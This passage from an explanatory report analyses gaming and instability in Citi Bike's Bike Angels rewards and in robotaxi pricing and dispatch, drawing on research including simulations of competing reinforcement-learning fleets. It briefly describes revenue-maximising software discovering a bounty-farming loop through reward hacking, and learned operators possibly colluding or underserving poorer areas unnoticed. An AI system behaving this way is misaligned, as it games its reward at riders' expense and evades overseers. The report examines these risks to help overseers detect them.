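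Software can fall into the same kind of loop during training. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) describe a program that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received a bonus for getting closer but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Adding bonuses to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a bonus never changes which behaviour is best if it equals the change in a score that depends only on the current state. If the program discounts future rewards, the bonus must discount the later score in the same way. They also proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best behaviour in some tasks.

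The theorem's result about loops applies to Citi Bike, but the theorem as a whole is not a model for Bike Angels, which is meant to change behaviour. The guarantee covers a single program that is subject to all the later consequences of its moves. A commuter who makes one helpful trip, by contrast, would still be paid for it and would not have to undo it.

Charging for damage is not enough if the rewards stay fixed for 15 minutes. Suppose two neighbouring stations are well balanced. Moving one bike from the first to the second does $1 of damage, and the next three do $2, $3 and $4. Bringing them back repairs the same damage in reverse order. A crew moves four bikes out, waits for an update and moves them back:

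| Payment rule | Four bikes out | Four bikes back | Crew's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only, fixed between updates | $0 | $16 | $16 |
| Rewards and charges, fixed between updates | −$4 | $16 | $12 |
| Rewards only, recalculated after every ride | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Rewards and charges, recalculated after every ride | −$10 | $10 | $0 |

With fixed values, the crew pays the low rate set while the stations were balanced and collects the high rate set after they became unbalanced, so the charge removes only a quarter of the profit. Triple points would cause a similar problem. If a rider without the bonus paid $1.60 a bike to empty a station and a partner with the bonus earned $4.80 a bike to refill it, they would still make $64 on twenty bikes.

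The argument holds even if the score is inaccurate. A score that ignores a full station around the corner may overpay for a single move, but nobody can collect that overpayment repeatedly by going in circles. However, the scoring rule must stay the same during the loop. If the forecast makes a bike worth more at 5 p.m. than at noon, someone can take it away cheaply at noon and return it at a profit at 5. Sometimes this is useful because it frees a dock for the afternoon, and sometimes it only exploits an error in the forecast.

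Lyft's ban on chained rides follows much the same principle, that a series of rides should earn no more than one ride with the same result. But Lyft has to find the offending rides and take back the points, whereas under the formula chaining rides would bring no profit.

### Who would pay for the repair

Most riders who worsen the balance are commuters going the same way as everyone else. At the ordinary rate, without triple points, a trip from an empty-looking station to a nearly full one could cost them up to $1.60. In the worst case, a commuter who paid that twice a day would spend more than the $239 annual membership fee in 75 working days, which shows why such charges would be unpopular.

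The designers ruled out dynamic pricing because the cities required Motivate to offer annual plans with unlimited rides. New York still restricts pricing. Its contract limits how fast Lyft can raise members' annual fees and per-minute charges for electric bikes (Pramik, Turnquist and Nay, 2025, *Citi Bike*), and a deal has now frozen those prices until May 2029 (Nessen, 2026, *NYC Citi Bike rides to be capped at $3.65 for members*). A charge for harmful trips would probably have to wait for the next contract. Lyft can raise prices more freely for non-members, but they cannot join Bike Angels, so charging them would do little to reduce flipping.

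The charge could also be unfair. The Comptroller found that riders in the Bronx were 89% more likely to encounter an unusable station than riders in the other boroughs. Bronx riders would often pay extra for taking one of the last bikes, even though Lyft's own lack of rebalancing partly caused the shortage. *Mamdani Won't Guarantee More Citi Bike Service* (Duggan, 2026) reports that full and empty stations were still a common complaint in November 2026.

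As a compromise, Lyft could deduct points only from Bike Angels who make harmful trips. Ordinary members would not be penalized, but Angels who also commute might leave the program, and a crew could recruit friends outside the program to empty the stations. Lyft could also limit which trips earn rewards. *Bike-Repositioning Using Volunteers* (2021) proposes concentrating volunteers on the most important routes to improve efficiency. A list of rewarded routes that left out one-block trips would also have stopped the loop on Broadway, though it would have denied rewards for some honest short moves.

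### Bounties for assets that move themselves

The Citi Bike evidence comes from people moving bikes that cannot move themselves, so applying it to autonomous assets is an inference. Suppose an electric bike run by software offers $5 to anyone who rides it from a quiet street to a busy station. Someone can ride it to the quiet street first and then claim the $5 for riding it back. If the software also sets the fare, it can add $5 to any trip that ends on the quiet street, which Lyft cannot do to its members. The round trip then earns nothing, but people who live on that street pay more to get home. The charge also fails if someone can take the bike to the quiet street in a van without renting it.

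An asset that collects bounties creates the opposite problem. If a city pays a robotaxi operator $5 for each empty car that arrives in a district short of cars, the operator can withdraw cars until there is a shortage and then send them back. This is profitable whenever the bounty exceeds the cost of the round trip. The Broadway crew had to recruit one another and run between stations, but dispatch software can repeat the loop all night. Software trained to maximise revenue could find this loop by trial and error, without anyone at the company planning it, just as the simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles.

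The city could bill the operator $5 whenever a departing car worsens the shortage. That is more practical than billing thousands of commuters, but some cars leave to carry passengers. If the charge applies to those trips too, the operator has a reason to refuse them or raise their fares. If those trips are exempt, the operator can collect a bounty when the cars return empty, even if it would have sent them back anyway.

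## How ride-hailing markets get stuck or oscillate

A fleet can also get into a bad state when nobody is gaming it. In a *wild goose chase*, too few cars are idle, so the app sends each car further to its next pickup. The longer drives keep cars busy, which leaves even fewer idle. In *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (2017), Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl worked out when this happens and looked for it in data from Uber, Knoepfle's employer.

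### Two ways to serve the same riders

A car that works through an app is idle, driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. Only idle cars are free to take a request, and each trip occupies a car from the moment the app assigns it. In a steady state, therefore:

trips per minute = (fleet − idle cars) / (pickup time + trip time)

Suppose a fleet has 100 cars, trips last 20 minutes, and the average pickup time in minutes is 40 divided by the square root of the number of idle cars. The formula uses a square root because quadrupling the number of idle cars across a two-dimensional city roughly halves the distance to the nearest one. With 36 idle cars, pickups take 6.7 minutes and the fleet serves 64 / 26.7 = 2.4 trips a minute. With 4 idle cars, pickups take 20 minutes and the fleet serves 96 / 40 = 2.4 trips a minute. Both states have 48 cars carrying passengers, but the first has 16 cars driving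 to pickups and the second has 48.

This fleet can serve at most 2.8 trips a minute, which it does with about 15 cars idle. With fewer idle, dispatching another car reduces the number of trips the fleet serves per minute, because pickups take longer for everyone.

If riders keep requesting 2.4 trips a minute however long they have to wait, the state with 36 idle cars is stable. When a busy spell leaves only 25 idle, the fleet can serve 2.7 trips a minute, so it catches up. The state with 4 idle cars is a tipping point. With 3 idle cars, the fleet can serve only 2.25 trips a minute, so it falls further behind until no car is idle.

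Real riders give up when the wait is too long, which can hold a fleet in the bad state. Suppose 4.4 people a minute would take a car that was already at the kerb, and each minute of pickup time lowers that number by 0.1. At the ordinary fare, the only steady state is then the one with 4 idle cars. The operator can get out of it by charging more:

| People a minute put off by a higher fare | Idle cars | Cars driving to a pickup | Pickup time | Trips a minute |
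|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 48 | 20 minutes | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 28 | 10 minutes | 2.8 |
| 1.33 | 36 | 16 | 6.7 minutes | 2.4 |

The moderate increase puts some people off, but the fleet carries more riders than before. The larger increase brings the number of trips back down to 2.4, with much shorter waits.

This makes withholding harder to detect. If 16 cars are idle during a surge, sending them to distant riders would reduce the number of people served, so the idle cars are weak evidence that the operator is creating a shortage. Having 36 idle cars is stronger evidence, because a lower fare would produce more trips. To distinguish the two cases, an overseer needs pickup times and the number of cars on their way to riders, as well as the number of idle cars.

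### What happened in Manhattan

Castillo and colleagues studied Uber trips in Manhattan in half-hour periods from December 2016 to February 2017. They grouped the periods by the number of drivers working, then compared the number of completed trips with the pickup times the app showed. The number of trips rose with pickup time up to about five minutes and then fell, with the fall clearest when few drivers were working.

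In the model, the ratio of idle cars to cars driving to a pickup also serves as a warning sign. A chase begins when this ratio falls below a threshold between a quarter and a half, depending on conditions. (In the example above, the threshold is a half and the ratio in the bad state is 0.08.) The ratio was below a half in 11.4% of the Manhattan observations and below a quarter in 1.36%. Pickup times and rider cancellations rose steeply as it approached a half. Surge pricing seems to have prevented chases at Uber most of the time, though the data contain no period without it for comparison.

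Castillo and colleagues then fitted their model to the data to estimate *welfare*, the total benefit to riders, drivers and the company after costs. A fare 30% above the best level reduced welfare by less than 4%, while a fare 30% below it reduced welfare by 41%. A company that had to charge the same fare all week would therefore choose a high one. In the model, the best single fare was above the best flexible fare in all but seven hours of the week.

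Surge pricing brings a much smaller gain when the alternative is a sensible fixed price. Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?*, estimated that surge pricing raised total welfare by 2.15% of Uber's gross revenue, compared with a uniform price that Uber chose. Riders gained 3.57% of gross revenue, while drivers lost 0.98% and Uber's current profits fell by 0.50%. Drivers who worked long hours lost the most.

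The market in the 2017 model collapses partly because drivers go home as their earnings fall. Robotaxis do not do that, so a robotaxi fleet should deteriorate less sharply. But a car still cannot take a new request while it drives to a distant pickup, and the operator cannot call in extra drivers when demand rises.

An operator can also refuse to match riders with cars that are too far away, which leaves some riders waiting until a car becomes free nearby. Castillo and colleagues argued in 2017 that riders would dislike the uncertainty and switch to a competing app, and they reported that Uber used a limit of around twenty minutes only to prevent extreme cases. The published version of the study, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (2025), found that some changes to matching can prevent wild goose chases but that surge pricing performs better. A regulator that caps fares in an emergency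 may still need a distance limit, because the cap removes surge pricing, the operator's other main way to prevent these chases.

### Why idle cars bunch up

The formula for pickup time assumes that idle cars are spread evenly or at random. Fielbaum, Cominetti and Correa showed in *The Increasing Gap Dynamics in a General Spatial Matching Model* (2026) that ordinary matching leaves them less evenly spread than random placement would. Each idle car covers the area in which it is the nearest one. When it takes a rider, its neighbours cover that area too, which leaves a larger gap. The next request is more likely to come from a large gap than a small one, and serving it removes a car from the edge of that gap, so the gap grows further.

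Better matching hardly helps. In one of their examples, four cars are on a circle with eight positions, and the longest gap is four positions. If the software always sends the nearest car, the longest gap after the next request averages 4.34 positions. With the best possible matching rule, it averages 4.18, so the gap still grows on average.

Fielbaum and colleagues also simulated 1,500 cars in Manhattan, using an hour of morning requests spread over five hours. They started with idle cars spread evenly across the street network. Early in the simulation, waiting times rose even though the number of idle cars was rising, because those cars were becoming less evenly spread. An overseer who tracked only the number of idle cars would have thought service was improving.

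The simulation did not include rebalancing, which Fielbaum and colleagues expect to help. A robotaxi operator has an advantage here because it can order idle cars to areas that are short of cars. But Fielbaum and colleagues warn that rebalancing may help little when demand is high, because few cars are idle then. The operator therefore has to start rebalancing before a shortage begins.

### Equilibria that nobody chose

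*Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) uses a *mean field game*, a model in which each of a very large number of players responds to the average behaviour of the rest. Drivers in the model choose whether to look for riders where they are or drive to another district. Unmatched riders eventually give up.

Li and colleagues found that even a city with only one district can have three equilibria with the same drivers and riders. Two of them resemble the states with 36 and 4 idle cars, since both serve every rider but leave different numbers of cars idle. In the third, no car is idle, riders queue, and some leave before they get a match. So an overseer could not predict how well the service would work from the fleet size, demand and matching rule alone, because that also depends on how the day has gone so far.

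With typical settings, the inefficient equilibrium served about 5–10% fewer trips. It occurred only in a narrow range near 25 drivers per square kilometre, and only when the app could match riders with drivers 2 kilometres or more away. In theory the loss has no upper limit, but it becomes extreme only if riders give up almost instantly.

A fixed limit on matching distance did not always remove the extra equilibria. Li and colleagues proved that an operator can remove them by adjusting the limit as the supply of drivers changes, always choosing the distance that minimises a driver's combined waiting and pickup time. The proof applies to a market in a steady state. It shows that there is only one equilibrium, but not that the market will reach it after a shock.

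### Fares that send cars to the wrong place

A fare can balance supply and demand where a trip starts and still leave cars where few people need them. *Iterative Network Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu and Ma, 2024) gives the example of Chicago's morning rush hour before the pandemic. More than 4,000 trips an hour ended downtown, but only a little over 1,000 started there. In Lake View, a residential area, over 1,000 trips an hour started and about 300 ended. If surge fees depend only on the pickup zone, two trips of the same length from the same street cost the same, even when one ends near the car's next rider and the other ends where many cars are already empty.

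Yu and Ma show the loss in a two-zone example with 240 drivers. Some riders want to go from the residential zone to downtown, others want to travel within downtown, and nobody wants to go back. Downtown has more cars than riders at any positive fare, so the software cuts the fare there to zero. Twenty riders a minute then take free trips, which occupy 200 drivers. The other 40 drivers can bring in only one rider a minute from the residential zone, at a fare of $92.10. Every zone's market clears, but welfare is only 72% of the best possible. The best fares would be $9.16 within downtown, serving eight riders a minute, and $36.65 from the residential zone, serving four.

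To find such fares, the software has to include the value of having a car in each place:

fare = trip cost + (trip time × rate per minute) + value of a car at the origin − value of a car at the destination

In the example, a car is worth $18.33 more in the residential zone than downtown, so a trip from there to downtown costs that much extra. The last two terms add up to zero over any round trip, as does the score that would have stopped the Citi Bike loop.

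Human drivers notice bad fares of this kind because some trips leave them much worse off than others, and they start to refuse those trips. Robotaxis would accept them all, so the operator would lose a useful warning. However, the loss from bad fares may be smaller than in the two-zone example if the operator also rebalances the fleet well. *Joint Pricing and Rebalancing of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Wollenstein-Betech, Paschalidis and Cassandras, 2020) models an autonomous fleet using New York trip data. In that model, which sets fares and empty trips together, basing fares only on the pickup zone reduced profit by 5–7%.

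Besbes, Castro and Lobel (2021) found in *Surge Pricing and Its Spatial Supply Response* that a platform may maximise revenue by using surge pricing to deliberately make the areas around a demand spike less attractive to human drivers. This encourages drivers in those areas to move towards the spike, but some move away from it. A robotaxi operator does not need this tactic to move its cars.

Operators rarely know how many people would ride at fares they have never charged, so they cannot calculate the best fares directly. Yu and Ma propose that the operator start with a small fare difference, such as $1 extra for trips downtown, watch the market for a week and then adjust again. They prove that this process gets close to the best outcome if conditions stay the same from week to week and each adjustment is small enough. Dispatch software has far less time to observe the result of one decision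 before it must make the next.

### How delay causes overshoot

Suppose the software counts the cars in a zone at regular intervals. If there is a shortage, it sends in *g* times the number of missing cars, and if there is a surplus, it sends away *g* times the number of extra cars. If these moves all finish before the next count, the shortage is multiplied by 1 − *g* each time, so it shrinks toward zero as long as *g* is between 0 and 2. At *g* = 1.5, for example, a shortage of 20 cars becomes a surplus of 10, then a shortage of 5.

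If the cars arrive later, the software is correcting a shortage that it saw *d* counts ago:

next shortage = current shortage − *g* × shortage *d* counts ago

The table shows what happens after a sudden shortage of 20 cars if the software always sends as many cars as are missing (*g* = 1). Negative numbers are surpluses.

| Count | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
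| No delay | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step delay | 20 | 20 | 0 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Two-step delay | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −20 | −40 | −40 | −20 | 20 |

With a one-step delay, the software sends 20 cars, but the next count still shows a shortage of 20, so it sends 20 more. The zone then swings between shortage and surplus forever. With a two-step delay, the swings grow. For a delay of *d* steps, the swings die away only if *g* is below 2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2)), which is 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-step delay and about 0.62 with a two-step delay.

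In the Manhattan data, Uber's software updated surge fees every two minutes. If dispatch software counted cars that often and the cars it sent took six minutes to arrive, they would first appear in the third count, which is a two-step delay. The software could then safely correct at most 62% of a shortage at each count. Counting every 30 seconds would lower the limit to about 14%, because the software would have more chances to react to the same shortage before any car arrived.

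A simple remedy is for the robotaxi operator to subtract the cars already on their way before sending more. The planner that Dai and colleagues designed tracks every car's destination and arrival time, so it has the data needed to do this. With this correction, the software in the table would send 20 cars once and stop.

The remedy works only for cars that the operator can count. The operator cannot know how many human drivers or riders will respond to a new fare, or when, and it cannot see a rival's dispatch orders. If two operators each send 20 cars in response to the same shortage of 20, their combined *g* is 2. The zone can then swing between shortage and surplus even with no delay, although each company's software would pass a test on its own.

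### Evidence from electricity and from real fleets

Electricity markets can have a similar problem. *Volatility of Power Grids Under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2012) models a grid that passes wholesale prices straight on to consumers. Consumers respond to the latest price, and their response changes the next one. The more strongly consumers respond to price compared with producers, the more volatile prices become, and eventually they become unstable.

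In the simplest version, each price error is the previous one multiplied by the ratio, with the sign reversed. At a ratio of 0.5, a price 1 cent too high is followed by one 0.5 cents too low, then one 0.25 cents too high. At 1.5, the errors grow from 1 cent to 1.5 cents and then 2.25 cents. Roozbehani and colleagues warned that storage and automatic controls would make demand more responsive, which could make prices less stable. One battery charging when electricity is cheap helps the grid, but thousands reacting to the same price can create the next peak in demand.

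This warning is theoretical, and there is little public evidence of such swings in real batteries or fleets. People deliberately caused the best-documented cycles, which are in the fares at Reagan National and the docks on Broadway. Yu and Ma cite work by Freund, who helped design Bike Angels, and van Ryzin on how driver supply could cycle when a platform uses two prices, but that work is also theoretical.

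The lack of evidence for swings is only weakly reassuring, because many would not show up in the available data. Castillo and colleagues averaged Uber's records over half-hour periods and all of Manhattan, which would hide a ten-minute swing between two neighbourhoods. Waymo's published totals of empty miles in California would hide such swings too.

### Models that prove stability

In a model of an autonomous fleet, Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues proved that an operator can always find fares that put the fleet in equilibrium, with idle cars in every region and no riders waiting. The fares must make the number of cars leaving each region equal the number arriving, and the fleet must be larger than the number of cars on the road at any time. They also proved that this equilibrium is locally stable, so if a small crowd appears, the fleet clears the queue and returns to equilibrium.

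The proof depends on assumptions that rule out most of the failures described above. Fares stay fixed while the fleet recovers, so they cannot overshoot. Travel times and the demand at each fare are constant. The software assigns cars within a region faster than riders arrive, and there is no separate pickup time, so a wild goose chase cannot start. The crowd must also be smaller than the number of idle cars in its region, which excludes the concert hall example.

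A stable equilibrium can still be bad. In this model, infinitely many sets of fares usually produce an equilibrium, including fares so high that nobody rides. The operator chooses among them according to its goal, which Wollenstein-Betech and colleagues took to be profit. In the New York data, choosing fares and rebalancing together was the most profitable method. Planning the rebalancing first and setting fares afterwards, as a company with separate departments might do, earned 9–16% less. Operators therefore have a reason to combine the two systems, and an overseer would then at least have a single goal to inspect.

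Turan, Pedarsani and Alizadeh (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing and Fleet Management for Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems*, studied an operator that also decides when to charge its cars. They proved that a fixed plan for fares, routes and charging can keep the queues stable. But their definition of stability requires only that a queue's length divided by the elapsed time shrinks towards zero, so a queue of hundreds of people that never clears would qualify. In simulation, the fixed plan did leave long queues.

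Turan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train software that responds to current queues, battery levels and electricity prices. In simulations of Manhattan and San Francisco, it kept queues up to 200 times shorter than the fixed plan did. However, the stability proof applies to plans whose long-run averages match a balanced flow of cars, and nothing guarantees that the trained software will maintain those averages in conditions it wasn't trained on. The simulations also assumed a single operator, constant travel times and riders who never left the queue. An overseer could ask for tests of the same software with slower traffic, riders who give up waiting and a second fleet that responds to the same shortages.

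## Two simulated robotaxi fleets that learned to compete

*Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing* (Toft, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second fleet of this kind. Two operators share a city, and each uses its own reinforcement learning software to learn how to set fares and move empty cars. Both start untrained and learn at the same time, so each has to adapt to a rival that keeps changing. The paper compares them with a single operator that owns all the cars. This kind of competition could come to Austin and Atlanta from 2028.

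### What each operator sees and chooses

The simulation covers one hour, from 7 to 8 p.m., in 20 steps of three minutes. At each step an operator knows how many idle cars it has in each region, where its other cars will arrive over the next six steps, how many riders are waiting for it, and how many requests it received in the last step. It also sees the rival's latest fares, but not the rival's cars or requests.

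For each region, the operator then picks a fare multiplier and the share of its idle cars that it wants there. The multiplier is between 0 and 2 and applies to the old taxi fare for every trip that starts in the region. A separate calculation finds the cheapest set of empty trips that gets close to the chosen shares. The reward is the operator's own profit, which is its fares minus the cost of driving with and without passengers.

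Riders choose between the two operators and some other way of travelling. Each operator has a score for each rider:

score = constant − 0.71 × rider's hourly wage × trip time − (average wage / rider's wage) × fare

The other way of travelling always scores zero. The chance that a rider picks an option is proportional to *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of that option's score. Toft and colleagues set the constant so that half of all potential riders take a robotaxi at the old taxi fares.

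Suppose each operator attracts a quarter of the riders on a trip where all riders earn the average wage. If one operator cuts its fare by $1, its share rises to 48% and its rival's falls to 17%. If an operator with no rival made the same cut, its share would rise from 50% to 73%. The cut nearly doubles requests for an operator with a rival but increases them by less than half for an operator without one, so competition should push fares down.

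The formula leaves out the wait for a pickup, and the trip takes equally long with either operator, so riders choose between the two on fare alone. They give up after six minutes without a car but otherwise ignore the wait. This probably makes price competition stronger than it would be on real streets, and it gives the operators little reason to shorten waits.

Toft and colleagues ran the simulation with 374 cars in San Francisco, 1,096 in Washington and 650 in southern Manhattan, using old taxi records for demand and fares. When there were two operators, each had half the cars. The operators trained on 150,000 simulated hours before ten test runs. These runs appear to use the same trained pair of operators, so the spread between them reflects random variation in demand and does not show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

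### Lower fares and longer waits

The table compares one operator with two when the software controls both fares and rebalancing, which Toft and colleagues call joint control. Profits are totals for the whole hour, with the two operators' profits added together.

| City and operators | Fare multiplier | Average wait (minutes) | Riders served | Requests not served | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
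| San Francisco, one | 0.88 | 1.57 | 1,274 | 24% | $12,286 |
| San Francisco, two | 0.64 and 0.67 | 1.95 and 1.85 | 1,379 | 36% | $10,415 |
| Washington, one | 1.02 | 0.64 | 3,860 | 7% | $16,816 |
| Washington, two | 0.90 and 0.90 | 1.73 and 1.71 | 4,414 | 22% | $13,461 |
| Manhattan, one | 1.02 | 1.71 | 3,528 | 20% | $18,504 |
| Manhattan, two | 0.96 and 0.96 | 2.03 and 2.06 | 3,561 | 32% | $17,481 |

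Competition lowered fares in all three cities, by about a quarter in San Francisco. It also increased the number of riders served, though by only 1% in Manhattan. Waits rose in every city and nearly tripled in Washington. Toft and colleagues attribute the longer waits to splitting the cars between two companies, since a rider who has requested a car from one company cannot get a closer car from the other.

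Unserved requests, calculated by subtracting the published total of rides from that of requests, rose more than the change in waits suggests. In Washington, 269 requests went unserved with one operator and 1,268 with two, though a few of these riders may still have been waiting when the hour ended. The lower fares attracted many more people than the same number of cars could carry. A regulator that looked only at fares and completed rides would see a clear improvement and miss the increase in unserved requests.

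Fines for high fares can produce the same trade-off even when an operator has no rival. Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) simulated a single operator with 850 cars in southern Manhattan in *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties*, and fined it for offering fares more than 20% above the old taxi fares. The largest fine reduced the share of travellers offered such fares from 22% to 1% and cut the operator's profit by 2.3%. But the number of riders who gave up waiting rose from 309 to 667. Travellers gained on average, though some in the evening peak were worse off.

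*Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) models two equal fleets without fares. Riders care only about the wait, so each takes whichever company's car is closer. The first company assigns its cars, and the second sees the assignment and takes as many riders as it can. In tests based on New York trip data, with 100 riders and 100 cars per company, the first company kept an average of 44 riders when it minimised its total driving distance, 50 when it repeatedly paired the closest remaining car and rider, and 53 with the best method tested, which planned for the rival's response.

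So competition over waits could improve service for some riders but also lead operators to choose assignments that need more driving than necessary. In both simulations, riders don't choose by both fare and wait, though real riders presumably weigh the two.

### When a simpler policy earned more

Toft and colleagues built on research with a single operator. Li's 2024 master's thesis, *Learning joint rebalancing and dynamic pricing policies for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand systems*, which led to a 2025 journal article with three of the same researchers, found that controlling pricing and rebalancing jointly worked better than controlling either alone in New York and San Francisco. Toft and colleagues found the same for their single operator, although the advantage varied by city. Joint control earned 22% more than rebalancing alone in San Francisco, 5% more in Washington and only $4 more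 in Manhattan, on a profit of about $18,500.

With two operators, joint control came first only in San Francisco:

| Policy of both operators | San Francisco | Washington | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old fares, no rebalancing | $6,391 | $13,172 | $16,048 |
| Old fares, idle cars spread evenly | $9,353 | $15,114 | $17,652 |
| Old fares, learned rebalancing | $10,066 | $15,620 | $18,134 |
| Learned fares, no rebalancing | $8,919 | $12,821 | $18,632 |
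| Learned fares and rebalancing | $10,415 | $13,461 | $17,481 |

In Washington and Manhattan, joint control earned less than spreading the idle cars evenly at the old fares, apparently for different reasons. In Washington, joint control served 4,414 riders, compared with 4,240 for learned rebalancing at the old fares, but its fares were about 10% lower. Toft and colleagues point out that the fixed-fare policy is unrealistic because it rules out price competition. Under that policy, the two companies behave as if they had agreed on a fare. The difference of $2,159, or 16%, is therefore a rough measure of what they would gain from such an agreement, and that gain gives them a motive to make one.

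It also affects how much competition seems to cost the operators. Toft and colleagues estimate a 7.1% loss of profit in Washington by comparing the best policy for one operator with the best for two, which uses fixed fares. With joint control in both cases, the loss is 20%.

In Manhattan, rebalancing cost more than it brought in. Joint control served 3,561 riders, compared with 3,338 under pricing alone, at almost the same fares. The two operators spent $1,379 on moving empty cars, but their profit before that expense was only $228 higher than under pricing alone. Toft and colleagues suggest that rebalancing is harder to learn against a rival, because sending a car across town pays off only if the demand is still there when it arrives, and that depends on fares the rival has not yet set.

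Training can also settle on a poor result when an operator has no rival. In Manhattan, a single operator that controlled only fares charged 1.07 times the old fares, served 2,778 riders and earned $17,004. Two rivals with the same kind of software charged 0.95 times the old fares and earned $18,632 between them. The rider formula gives the same total demand at a given fare whether one company charges it or two, so the single operator could have charged 0.95 and should have earned at least about as much as the two rivals combined. Its software had settled on a fare that was worse for both the company and riders, and an overseer would have been wrong to take the high fare as evidence of skilful profit-seeking.

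A related problem arises when a regulator calculates a fine from the equilibrium it expects. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) points out that a regulated market may have several equilibria, and operators may settle on a different one.

### The smaller fleet charged more

Toft and colleagues also divided the 650 Manhattan cars unequally. With equal fleets, both operators charged 0.96 times the old fares. When one had 65 cars and the other 585, the smaller operator charged 1.10 times the old fares and the larger 0.93 times. The smaller operator could carry few riders, so it gained little from a low fare. It earned about $36 per car, compared with $24 for the larger operator and $27 for each operator when the fleets were equal.

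An overseer who looked for market power by finding the highest fare would therefore pick the wrong company. Toft and colleagues conclude that unequal fleets reduce direct price competition. But most riders used the larger operator, so the average fare multiplier, weighted by riders, was about 0.95, slightly lower than with equal fleets and below the 1.02 that a single operator charged. The two operators' combined profit also fell by 5%. In this simulation, a rival with a tenth of the cars was enough to hold fares down. That is encouraging, but the larger operator had no way to buy more cars or drive the smaller one out of business, and its riders would switch companies for a small saving.

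When fares are fixed, a small company may adapt by serving fewer places. Chen and Geroliminis (2026), in *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets*, calculated equilibria for two companies that divide their cars between a congested city centre and another region. With 500 cars in total, the smaller company stayed out of the centre until it had more than 7.6% of them. The threshold was 13.7% with 300 cars and 22.9% with 200. Each threshold is roughly 40 cars, so in these examples the number of cars mattered more than the market share. A new company that avoids the centre may just be too small to serve it well, so its absence is weak evidence of a deal to divide the city.

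### Cars moved towards richer areas

In another Manhattan test, average wages ranged from $10 to $30 an hour across regions. Both operators moved empty cars from low-income to high-income areas and raised their fares, increasing the average fare multiplier from 0.96 to about 1.3. Combined profit rose by 35% to $23,565, while the number of riders served fell by 16% to 2,991. Empty trips more than doubled.

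The software had data only on cars, queues, requests and fares, not on income. It learned that riders in some areas kept requesting cars at fares that deterred riders elsewhere. A rule against using income data would not have prevented this. To detect the pattern, an overseer would have to compare fares, waits and unserved requests across neighbourhoods, because the list of inputs would not reveal it.

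Part of the result is built into the rider formula, which gives each dollar of fare three times as much weight for someone who earns $10 an hour as for someone who earns $30. Real differences may be smaller. However, Kügler and colleagues found gaps in service even though all their simulated travellers had the same wage. Without regulation, the gaps were concentrated in four low-demand regions in southern Manhattan, where the old fares were high for the length of the trip. In two of these regions more trips started than ended, so the operator had to keep sending empty cars back.

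Kügler and colleagues tested fines for serving less than 60% of the travellers in a region. They calculated this percentage from everyone who wanted to travel, including those who took public transport. If they had counted only people who requested a robotaxi, the operator could have met the target by raising fares until few people requested one.

Without fines, service fell below the target in 26% of cases, counting each region at each time step. The strongest fines reduced this to 16%. They worked in the afternoon, when the operator lowered fares in the south and sent spare cars there. By evening about 97% of the fleet was in use, so improving service in one region tended to worsen it in another.

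A second program, acting as the regulator, learned to adjust the fines every hour. At moderate settings, it scored 10.5–15.6% better than fixed fines of the same average size on a measure that counts both poor service and the size of the fines. It lowered the fines in the evening, when they no longer had much effect. Adding cars also helped. In a version with fairly light fines, increasing the fleet from 850 to 1,250 cars reduced the failures from 19% of cases to 9%. Kügler and colleagues left competing operators to future work, so it is unknown whether the fines would work as well when a fined company can lose riders to a rival.

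### Hiding the rival's fares changed little

Toft and colleagues repeated the Manhattan tests with each operator's fares hidden from the other. Under joint control, combined profit was $17,689 with the fares hidden and $17,481 with them visible, a difference smaller than the usual variation between test runs. Fares were the same in both cases. Toft and colleagues suggest that a rival's fares may add more noise than useful information while both operators are still learning. Another likely reason is that an operator can tell from its own requests when the rival has become cheaper.

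Fare data might still help operators collude. In the simulation, each hour starts afresh, so an operator cannot punish a rival for an earlier fare cut. The two operators' fares clearly did not reach the single operator's, but Toft and colleagues did not calculate what fully competitive operators would charge, so the fares could still be somewhat too high. They leave collusion to future work, although it has emerged in simulations of simpler markets.

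In the Manhattan simulation, when the software controlled only fares, one operator started the hour with slightly lower fares in four busy regions, and the other had lower fares everywhere else. Toft and colleagues interpret this as selective undercutting. Two companies that had agreed to divide the city might produce a similar pattern, so an overseer would find it hard to tell competition from collusion.

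### Steady profits in training are not a test of stability

Toft and colleagues report that learning converged, meaning that each operator's profit levelled off during training. This is useful to know because two programs that keep reacting to each other might never have settled. But the test hours had the same average demand as the training hours, and each operator faced the rival it had trained with. The tests included nothing like a concert that ends early, a traffic jam, or a rival that updates its software overnight. Li found that software trained for a single operator also worked well in cities it had not been trained on, but it faced no rival there.

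A sudden change could even alter which policy is best. In *Spatiotemporal Pricing and Fleet Management of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Networks*, Lai and Li (2022) calculated fares and car movements for a single operator in Manhattan. When the operator could predict demand accurately, rebalancing added little to the profit from pricing alone, but after an unexpected surge in demand it added a lot. With rebalancing, the disruption spread to more of the city but ended sooner. Pricing alone was the most profitable policy for Toft and colleagues' two operators in Manhattan, but it might not be after an unexpected surge.

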